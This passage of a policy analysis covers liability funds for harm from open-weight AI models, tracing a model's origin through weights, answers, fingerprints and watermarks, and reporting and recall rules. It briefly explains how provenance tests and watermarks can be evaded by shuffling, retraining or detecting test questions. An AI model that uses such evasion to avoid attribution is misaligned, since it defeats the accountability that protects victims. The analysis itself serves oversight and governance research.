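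Alberta makes the industry pay, and its backlog is growing too. The Narwhal reported in August 2026 that the Orphan Well Association, which runs the fund, had 7,382 wells left to seal and had sealed 721 in its last financial year. At that rate the work would take about ten years if no more companies failed. But in April one company, Long Run Exploration, left it 2,980 wells.

Yewchuk (2026), in *The Orphan Well Association Annual Report 2025/2026*, estimates the cost of the backlog of orphan wells at C$1.66 billion, more than double the 2021 figure. The association also owes C$330 million in government loans. The association compares the backlog to a 30-year mortgage, but Yewchuk replies that "this mortgage holder will continue buying more house each year". Yewchuk traces the problem to a bargain in which oil companies agreed to pay for orphan wells and the province agreed to regulate well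 sales lightly. Industry groups appoint five of the association's six directors, although the government has the final say on the levy.

The companies paying the levy may also leave orphan wells themselves. Alberta has 77,932 idle wells, and closing all its conventional oil and gas sites would cost about C$38 billion (Anderson 2026, *Alberta Energy Regulator pegs oil and gas clean-up bill at $38 billion*). This year's levy is about 0.4% of that cost. Landowners are challenging the alleged underfunding in court (Global News, *Alberta landowners challenge ‘chronic underfunding’ for orphan well cleanup*).

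Alberta now plans a fund that would collect money earlier. According to Global News' *Rancher says Alberta well cleanup fund a positive step*, companies would pay up to C$50,000 at first and more over ten years, and the money would stay with each well even if its owner changed. Tying the money to individual wells makes the plan closer to a bond than to a shared fund.

Australia has a narrower levy, which pays for the cleanup of the Northern Endeavour, an oil vessel whose owner collapsed in 2020. Offshore producers pay A$0.48 for each barrel of oil or its equivalent in gas. They paid A$1.155 billion over the first three years, according to figures in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Offshore petroleum cost recovery levy*. *Northern Endeavour cleanup cost set to exceed $2b* (Milne, 2026) reports that the government has spent A$1.5 billion on the first of three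 phases and that some in the industry fear a final bill above A$2.5 billion. At about A$385 million a year, the levy could raise A$2.5 billion in six and a half years, before it ends in 2030.

The industry's trade association called the levy a "terrible precedent", according to AOG Digital's *Gov't Stuns Oil Firms with Levy to Decommission Abandoned Timor Sea Field*. Woodside, which sold the oil fields to the company that failed, now pays at the same rate as competitors that had no say in the sale. The levy still raises the money, because a producer can't move its gas field to another country to avoid it.

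### Flat fees and leaking fuel tanks

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. A fund creates moral hazard if a careless company pays no more than a careful one. The effect can be large, as it was with underground fuel tanks at American petrol stations.

In 1988 federal rules began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover them, financed mostly by fuel taxes. Owners also paid a small registration fee, which was the same for a rusting steel tank as for a new one with double walls. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

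The private insurers set premiums according to risk. One charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 to insure a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. Owners therefore had a reason to replace old tanks before they leaked.

The average number of leaks a year per 100 facilities fell by 61% in Michigan, from 6.51 to 2.56, and by 46% in Illinois, from 5.23 to 2.82. Some decline was likely everywhere because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimates that Michigan's switch cut leaks by more than 20%, after allowing for the trend in neighbouring states. That prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

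Michigan started with more leaks and slightly older tanks, so it may have had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance might also have been hiding leaks to keep their premiums down, but inspections and fines of $11,000 a day made that risky. The result is strong evidence against flat fees where insurers can easily see what makes some customers riskier.

A fund for AI could base its charges on how well a model performs on hacking tests before release, or on whether the developer filtered dangerous material from the training data. These are much rougher guides to risk than the age of a tank. But under a flat fee, Moonshot would pay the same for K3.1 Pro whether or not it had first reduced the model's hacking ability.

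### How reactor owners share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs who pays for nuclear accidents in the United States. The operator of each large power plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year, however safe its own plants are. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and the owners' payments come to about $16 billion.

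Once that money runs out, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. Critics call this limit a subsidy to nuclear power. In exchange for the limit, operators give up some of their usual defences after a serious release of radiation, including the argument that they weren't negligent. If claims might exceed the total, a federal court divides the money and can reserve some for illnesses that appear later.

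The scheme has worked for small claims, but the shared layer is untested. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the cover for that plant. The accident led the industry to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect member companies' plants. Sharing the cost of accidents may have encouraged owners to watch one another, but owners also feared that another accident would turn the public against every reactor.

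Price-Anderson would be harder to copy for AI. It spreads the cost over many reactors that can't move, and the regulator can require each owner to show that it could pay. If 12 AI developers had to share the $15 billion that the developer in the running example can't pay, each would owe $1.25 billion. A disaster caused by one company's AI model could wipe out much of the market value of every AI developer at once, whereas an electricity company can usually go on selling power after a reactor accident elsewhere.

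Collecting in advance avoids that problem but takes time. America's fund for oil spills, financed mainly by a tax on each barrel, grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Victims of an attack four years after a model's release couldn't wait that long for a new fund to grow. Lawmakers could let the fund borrow from the government and repay the loan from later levies, though Alberta's experience suggests they would be tempted to keep those levies low.

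### The AI Superfund and shared residual liability

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) suggests spreading the cost of AI harm across the industry by adapting a Vermont law that charges large fossil fuel companies for the state's costs from climate change. The law covers companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2024. Under the AI version, if cyberattacks increased and investigators could trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI, the developers would pay part of what the government spent on recovery.

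Frazier calls the tracing "a big assumption", and it is harder than the comparison with climate change suggests. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a state can divide the bill according to how much each company emitted. AI models differ in what they can do, and there is no common unit for the harm they add. Frazier hoped that a handful of companies, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would account for most of the harm, but Moonshot and other Chinese developers have since made that less likely. The money would reimburse public spending, so a shop that lost sales in the attack would receive nothing directly.

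*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme closer to Price-Anderson. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Because each company could have to pay for its rivals' mistakes, it would have a reason to monitor them and share safety tools with them.

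To limit moral hazard, the other companies would normally pay only after the responsible one had exhausted its own money. Friedman worries that this rule could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so the law might allow the others' payments to start earlier and treat them as loans. That exception would be easy to abuse, since almost any frontier developer could claim to be close to such a discovery.

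The proposal would do nothing for most victims in the running example unless the underlying law also changed. If the law lets them recover only $3 billion, a developer worth $5 billion can pay in full and there is no residual to share. If the law let them recover all $20 billion, the residual would be $15 billion. If the proposal applied only when a developer ran out of money, victims would get nothing when a solvent developer abroad refused to pay, so the trigger should also include a judgment that nobody can enforce.

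### Who should contribute

Friedman suggests measuring a company's risk by a formula that includes computing power, the number of weights in its models and its revenue from AI. The choice of measure would largely decide who pays. Suppose four contributors have to cover the $15 billion. Companies A and B keep their models closed. Company C sells access to its models and has published the weights of six. A university laboratory has published four small models and earns nothing from them. The shares of computing power and revenue in the table are assumed.

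| Contributor | Share of computing power | Share of revenue | Bill by computing power | Bill by revenue | Bill by number of open releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 50% | 70% | $7.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $0 |
| B (closed) | 30% | 25% | $4.5 billion | $3.75 billion | $0 |
| C (open) | 18% | 5% | $2.7 billion | $0.75 billion | $9 billion |
| University laboratory | 2% | 0% | $0.3 billion | $0 | $6 billion |

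A charge based on revenue would be the easiest to collect, but the two closed companies would pay 95% of it. Computing power reflects a model's ability a little better than revenue does, although a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Charging the same amount for every release would ruin the laboratory over models that may be too weak to help an attacker. The charge for each release should therefore depend on how the model performs in tests of dangerous abilities, and be zero for weak models.

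The fund could also charge developers that don't release their weights, because criminals misuse closed models too, some open models may have been distilled from closed ones, and closed developers have more money. But if closed developers paid for most of the harm from open releases, Company C could publish a dangerous model and its rivals would pay for most of the damage. The fund would then encourage dangerous releases.

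Friedman's argument about monitoring is also weaker for open weights. Companies A and B can't watch copies of C's model any better than C can, so their best protection would be to stop C from releasing it, which would also remove a free alternative to their own models. Friedman would exempt safety agreements between companies from competition law if necessary, but an agreement not to publish weights could raise prices as well as improve safety. A regulator should have to approve any such agreement.

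A fund with two accounts would be fairer. Developers that publish capable models, and companies that sell access to those models, would pay into one account for harm that investigators traced to open models. All frontier developers would pay into the other for attacks that clearly used AI when nobody could identify the model. Company C would bear more of the risk it creates, and A and B would not pay for a release they had no part in.

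### Charging foreign developers

Superfund collects from foreign chemical makers indirectly, by taxing whoever imports their products. If an importer doesn't provide information about a product's ingredients in time, it can owe a penalty tax of 10% of the product's value. A government could similarly charge American companies that sell access to Kimi K3, and charge them more if Moonshot didn't disclose its computing power or safety tests. Those companies would then have a reason to ask Moonshot for that information.

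Free downloads have no price to tax, and a fee for each download would mostly lead people to download from a host in another country. Taxing only paid access would favour customers with enough hardware to run the model themselves. Domestic companies would therefore pay for some harm done with foreign models, much as Australian gas producers pay for a vessel they never owned. A low levy would be less unfair but would leave less for victims.

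### Whether victims must identify the model

Shared residual liability applies only after a court holds a particular company liable, so victims would still have to prove which model the attackers used. The rule is designed for insolvent developers and would not help when the developer is anonymous. Orphan funds can pay without a court first holding a company liable. The American oil spill fund can pay for clean-up and some lost earnings even when nobody can identify the source of the spill. If investigators later find the ship, the government can sue its owner.

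An oil spill is easy to recognize, however, while an attack by an AI agent may look like the work of a fast human. An AI fund that paid for every cyberattack would become general insurance paid for by AI developers, but if it required firm proof that AI was involved, most victims would get nothing.

The fund could instead pay for a proportion of each loss. Suppose investigators concluded that 40% of the losses from a certain kind of attack would not have happened without open models. The fund could then pay each victim 40% of their loss, which would be $8 billion of the $20 billion in the running example. Some victims of attacks that used AI would receive too little, and some people whose attackers never used AI would receive a payment. But the industry as a whole would pay for roughly the harm it had added. The 40% would be hard to calculate and open to dispute, because it is an estimate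 of marginal risk.

Full compensation could lead organisations to neglect their security. To prevent this, the fund could decline to cover the first part of each organisation's loss, and pay less to any organisation that had ignored a known flaw for months. Patients injured in the attack had no control over the hospital's security, so the fund should pay them first and in full.

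## Monitoring a model after its weights are public

If an AI fund paid victims 40% of their losses, someone would have to work out that percentage. Investigators would have to know how often attackers use open models, which ones they use and who altered them. Lawmakers could try to get that information by making developers monitor their models after release.

### Thirty years of groundwater tests

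American hazardous waste law shows how extensive such a duty can be. When a hazardous waste landfill closes, EPA's rules normally require the owner to look after it for 30 years, though the regulator can shorten or extend that period. The owner maintains the cover, pumps out contaminated liquid and tests the groundwater, comparing water leaving the edge of the landfill with water flowing towards it, which shows the natural background. If the outgoing water contains significantly more of a listed chemical, the owner must tell the regulator in writing within seven days and apply within 90 days for a stricter testing programme. The owner may also try to prove that the chemical came from somewhere else.

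The regulator can check all of this. The permit specifies the wells, the chemicals and the test methods. Inspectors can enter the site, copy the records and take their own samples. At the end, an engineer has to certify that the owner followed the approved plan.

A developer has nothing like a test well on a stranger's computer, and no right to go in and inspect one.

### What a developer can still observe

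The developer can see what other people make public. Hugging Face alone held 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025 (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*). Many of them name the model they came from, so a developer can search for derivatives of its own, including those advertised as having no safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

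Download counts are public too, but they are a poor measure of use. A company may download a model every time it starts a new server, while someone else may download it once and pass it to a thousand people. Some developers also ask for information before a download. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of Swiss open models, describes a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The licence lets users redistribute the models, so the page has no record of anyone who gets a copy from a friend.

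A developer that also sells access to its model can watch for abuse on its own service. Tse and colleagues suggest inferring from that abuse what people may be doing with downloaded copies. The inference is rough because careful criminals have good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs. Developers can also collect reports of incidents from users, security companies and the police.

The developer can't monitor private copies of a released model. The weights are only numbers and can't send messages back. The software that runs them could, but users can replace it. Even if a law made this monitoring possible, it would take away the privacy that draws many businesses to open models.

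### Tracing a model from its weights

When investigators find a suspicious model, they can test whether it descends from a known one. The most reliable tests compare weights. Training starts from random weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to tell whether two models started from the same ones.

The small units in each layer of a model can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. There is therefore no reason for two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions, but a derivative keeps its parent's arrangement. The test measures how closely the positions match and calculates the chance of such a close match between unrelated models.

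Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One derivative had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent, and the test still identified the two as related.

Anyone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the units afterwards. Zhu and colleagues built a second test, which first works out which units correspond. It still worked after shuffling, changes of architecture and even the retraining of whole layers, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error. Cruder comparisons fail more easily. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one measure based directly on the weights almost completely failed after pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller.

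Weight tests require a copy of the suspect model's weights, so they work on a public file or a seized computer, but not on a service that only returns answers. They also can't detect distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights.

### Tracing a model from its answers

Investigators who can only question a model can check whether it has inherited another model's mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model reliably gets wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do. In one demonstration, a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answers as its parent on 39 of 40 such questions, compared with 10 for an unrelated model. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones.

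An error rate of 1% is low for checking one suspect model but high for searching through many. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, ten of which are derivatives. The method would find about nine of them but also flag about ten unrelated models, so fewer than half of its matches would be right. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, for example by detecting the questions and changing the answers.

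Earlier methods compare the two models' answers more directly. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) measures their similarity against a baseline of unrelated control models, since any two models will sometimes give the same answer. But Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that separately trained models that learned from similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its derivative.

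Kuditipudi and colleagues' own method uses the order of the training data. A model retains later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and its derivatives inherit this pattern. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model could match that order only by luck. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 retrained versions of small research models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a match by luck was at most about one in 100 million. The method requires the developer to have kept its training records, and investigators must know or estimate the probability that the suspect model assigns to each piece of training text.

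Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its writing alone, which would help a victim who has only a fraudulent e-mail. They repeated the last part of the original training with the data in different orders, then checked whether the text fitted the real model better than these copies. This worked with a few hundred tokens of text, but repeating even 1% of the training of a model as large as Kimi K3 would be expensive. A version without retraining needed several hundred thousand tokens, more than most attacks would leave behind. Both results come from far smaller models than Kimi K3.

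### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can also mark a model before releasing it, for example by planting a fingerprint, usually by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. Further training can remove the fingerprint. In tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), retraining on ordinary public data erased one earlier kind of fingerprint entirely, while *KinGuard*'s own fingerprint survived both retraining and merging with another model. But once a developer reveals the secret prompt in court, other people can use it to train the model to stop giving the odd answer.

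A watermark makes a model's text identifiable. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and generation is biased towards the green ones. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens. A text with 90 would be more than six standard deviations above that, far too many to be chance. A closed service can apply the key as it generates each answer. With an open model, the user controls generation, so the developer has to train the bias into the weights.

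The preference fades when people retrain the model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put several watermarks into a Llama 2 model and then modified it in common ways. The table gives their results for one leading design, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

| Change to the model | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
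| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% |
| 500 steps of further training on mathematics | 75% |
| 500 steps of further training on general web text | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of further training on general web text | 22% |

None of the designs they tested was durable. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, have since made a watermark that survives merging much better, by simulating merges while training the watermark into the model. Further training still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the new training, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Users can weaken a watermark in these ways without trying to, and an attacker might remove it deliberately.

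### What a trace could prove in court

Suppose police seize a server used in the $20 billion attack and find a model on it. A test of its weights could show almost beyond doubt that the model is related to the developer's, and files on the server might show that the attackers used it. The victims would then have identified the model, which is often the hardest part of their case. They would still have to show that the attack wouldn't have happened without the model.

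The test shows that two models are related but not which came first, so the victims would also need dated copies. They might find whoever modified the model by searching public sites for the version closest to the seized one. That would identify an account, which may not lead to a person.

If the attackers rented the model from a host, investigators could query the hosted model and compare its answers with the original's. A match would support the host's records but would be weak evidence alone. If the victims have only malicious code, a watermark in it might point to the original model. Failing to find one would prove very little, since ordinary retraining removes most of the signal.

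American federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. This favours tests that calculate the chance of a false match, such as Zhu and colleagues' first test and the one based on training order. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, which produces a list of possible ancestors that includes the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. But its experiments covered only models with up to 3 billion weights.

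Courts would also have to guard against false claims about which model another was derived from. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers a company that falsely claims someone else's model as a descendant of its own to take the credit. A modifier facing a lawsuit might instead falsely claim that its model descends from a richer developer's, to shift the blame.

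Developers have shown little public interest in tracing. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of 16 prominent open models and found that none of it mentioned tracing as a safety measure, although some developers may do it without saying so.

### How use restrictions disappear

A licence or policy that bans hacking can help a developer only if later users can find it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that only 106 (21.2%) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had an acceptable-use policy. They add that American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that users never clearly accepted, and that standard open-source licences conflict with such policies by allowing any use. A download page that records agreement, like the one for Apertus, addresses the problem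 of acceptance, but only for people who download the model there.

Xu and colleagues studied what happens to licence restrictions as people build models on top of other models. They collected the public information on every Hugging Face repository they could reach and found 1,033,781 links between a parent and a derivative. They then used a program to search the licence texts for ethical restrictions, such as bans on malware or surveillance. In a test on 200 licences labelled by a person and an AI model, 96% of the restrictions the program reported were real, and it found 91% of those present.

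The study then followed 1,916 original models with such restrictions and their 133,812 descendants. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about a fifth would still display one after three generations.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record was complete enough to tell which restrictions applied. The record was sufficient for 38% of models after one generation, roughly half over the next three generations, and 9% after seven. They call seven generations the "governance horizon" because the share first falls below 20% there. The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since most models already lacked a sufficient record after one generation. A model with a sufficient record may also still violate the restrictions. For example, a derivative that wrongly declares an unrestricted licence counts as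 auditable because an auditor can see the conflict.

Licence restrictions persisted better in software packages. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main library of packages for the Python programming language, where each package lists the others it depends on. Restrictions weakened over the first two steps of the dependency chain and then levelled off. A derivative model has its parent's abilities whether or not its maker mentions the parent, so information about the parent survives only if each person in the chain repeats it.

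Xu and colleagues simulated three ways Hugging Face could require better records. Two copied missing licence information from a model's ancestors. These made no difference until the platform enforced them for more than half of the models with missing information, because many model families have no licence information anywhere. The third made every uploader declare a licence and treated a model as restricted if there was nothing to inherit. At 75% enforcement, it extended the horizon from seven generations to about 20. Part of that gain comes from treating models as restricted by default, which gives an auditor a definite answer even if the original developer never restricted anything.

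The study covers one website at one time, and a restriction may still be legally binding even when it is no longer displayed. Missing restrictions matter less to the victims of a cyberattack than tracing does, because criminals ignore licences. They matter more to a company that builds a product on a fifth-generation model without knowing that its use is forbidden.

### Monitoring duties in Europe

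*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares how the EU, the United States, China and Britain govern open models. It finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model. The rules on what happens after release differ just as much.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. Moonshot's special terms for large resellers probably disqualify Kimi K3.

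The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The hypothetical open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which fell well short of the ARCH Act's threshold, would fall just short of this one. Training it on 34 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would make it exceed the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

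Providers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. They can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which commits them to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and modifiers to report incidents. An open-weight developer can do all of this without access to private copies. But it can't check its own logs to find out whether its model was involved, and the Code's reporting deadlines start only when the company learns that it was.

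This gives a developer a reason not to look very hard. A landfill owner has to take samples on a schedule, even if it would rather not know the results. The Code would be stronger for open models if it set a similar schedule for searching public repositories and testing popular derivatives.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, though the provider cannot recall copies that people hold privately.

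### Reporting in the United States and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
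|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Learning that the model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred |

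Neither state requires a developer to monitor private copies, and the definition of an incident is poorly suited to open models. One category in California's law covers death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights or unauthorised modification of them, but an open licence authorises both access and modification. Another category is catastrophic harm, which includes a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed the model throughout the $20 billion attack, the developer might not have to report it.

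California also lets members of the public report incidents. This is more useful for open models, because a hospital's security team, for instance, may discover which model attackers used long before the developer does.

The federal government's voluntary review of new models excludes those with open weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

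Under Chinese rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must act against users who break the law with it, and must keep records and report to the authorities. This duty depends on control of the service, so it covers Moonshot's own chatbot but not copies of Kimi K3 that others run.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, addresses open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework, version 3.0 of which it published in September 2026. Tse and colleagues cite that version, though their text calls it 2.0. By their account, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. A developer can do all of this at release, without later access to the model. But these recommendations concern information and produce no evidence of what users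 then do. Beijing has not ended open releases, though many observers expected it to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that they "have kept coming".

### What developers propose for themselves

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues are unusually frank about these limits. They cite *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, to support their point that there is no central place from which to monitor released models.

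Tse and colleagues propose indirect ways to monitor a model after its weights are public. Developers would test derivative models on public sites, study abuse of comparable closed services, and share early warnings with one another. Hosts would take over some checks on customers and usage. Tse and colleagues accept that these methods "do not close the visibility gap".

They also recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can do some of the monitoring while it still has logs. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI had selected security partners test the model first, then widened access, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights. A longer period would reveal more about misuse, although attackers could wait for the download.

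In the framework, Tse and colleagues call it an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. They hope that transparency and outside scrutiny will partly address it. Their description is fair because the law is unsettled, but Z.AI could itself be liable if lawmakers decided the question in victims' favour.

Lawmakers can require developers to preserve evidence before settling that question. Each developer could give a regulator dated copies of its weights, the keys to any watermark or fingerprint, and a sample of its training data in the order it was used. The regulator would keep these because a developer may go bankrupt or lose its records. If police seized a modified model four years later, they could test where it came from without the developer's help.

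## What remediation can mean when copies cannot be recalled

Tracing a seized model to its developer lets a court know whom to charge, but every other copy still works. Oil regulators have an easier job when a well is plugged, because the method and likely cost are well known and the work ends when they approve it. The crew pulls out the tubing, pumps cement to the depths where oil, gas or water could move, tests the plugs and cuts off the steel casing below ground.

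Nobody can recall every copy of a released model, but clean-up law has never required removing the hazard itself. Under Superfund, an emergency response can include fencing off a site, temporarily housing people elsewhere, or bringing them clean water while the chemicals stay in the ground. Most of what a developer can do after release similarly protects people from a danger that remains.

### Taking the model down

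The quickest step is to remove the files from the main repositories. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the files, and some uploaded them to Hugging Face again. Hosting companies sold access to the largest version. Microsoft had released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable copyright permission, so people could legally keep and share their copies.

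Meta had a stronger legal position a year earlier but little more success. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later someone posted them as a torrent, which lets users download a file in pieces from one another without a central site. Meta sent copyright complaints to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the torrent kept circulating. Some developers who had retrained LLaMA avoided sharing Meta's weights by publishing only the differences between those weights and their own, which anyone with a copy of the original could add back to get the retrained model. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

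Few people thought either model was very dangerous, and hosts might cooperate more in removing one that was. Takedowns should also work better for the largest models. Hardly any criminals own machines that can run Kimi K3, so if Hugging Face deleted the files and companies stopped selling access, many users would lose the model in practice.

A developer that wants to take down a released model has to act fast. Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. By early September the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads, three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. A takedown then would have had to cover those 40 derivatives as well as the original, and it would still have missed every private copy.

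### Safer versions and warnings

A developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, which works for accidental flaws. If a model often writes insecure code, businesses that use it have good reason to switch, and a host can move thousands of customers at once. But Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, a single flaw can cause failures in all of them, and a fix reaches only those who install it.

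A newer version may also be more dangerous overall. Moonshot took steps to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model is still much better at hacking than Kimi K3. Persuading people to replace K3 with K3.1 Pro would not make anyone safer from cyberattacks.

Warnings have similar limits. They help a company that didn't know its model had a fault, but only if the developer can reach the company. Collecting contact details on the download page makes this easier, though it misses people who got their copies privately. Criminals can also learn what the model can do from a detailed public warning, so the developer should first tell the defenders who can act on the information.

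### Repairing the targets

EternalBlue is the best precedent for cleaning up after a hacking tool that nobody can recall. The US National Security Agency reportedly developed it to break into Windows computers, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, and any computer with the fix was safe however many copies of the tool existed. But many organisations hadn't installed the fix. In May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

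Fixing the software that a model could be used to attack is the nearest equivalent to plugging a well. Each fix permanently closes one route of attack, whether the attacker uses the original model, a modified copy or a rival model. Victims don't have to prove which model an attacker would have used.

A developer can help by using its own model to look for software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its closed model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any wider release. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published. Z.AI says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model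 is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

These totals count flaws that someone has found. A maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to write each fix, and every user has to install it. Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The browser test that British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 measured much the same skill, turning known flaws into working attacks. As models improve at this, organisations will have less time to install each fix.

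Britain's NCSC found that attackers using AI mostly exploit familiar weaknesses. If so, paying hospitals to install existing fixes and replace old machines may prevent more harm than searching for new flaws, though it would give a developer less impressive numbers to announce.

### Checks outside the computer

Some misuse requires a physical step that other people can block. Someone who uses a model to design a dangerous virus or toxin still has to make it, and may need to order DNA from a supplier. Many DNA suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

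Better AI can weaken this screening, but companies can improve it in response. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers used openly available design tools to design versions of dangerous proteins that had unfamiliar sequences but might still work. Screening programs missed many of them. The researchers warned the suppliers privately, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, without any developer having to withdraw a design tool.

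The remaining 3% could still matter, and a criminal can look for a company that doesn't screen its orders. Cyberattacks also have no equivalent of the DNA supplier who can refuse an order, because an attacker may need only a model, a computer and an internet connection.

### What the European Commission could order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request.

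The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is an attempt to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. If the Commission applied these definitions to models, a provider could comply by making a serious effort, even if copies survived.

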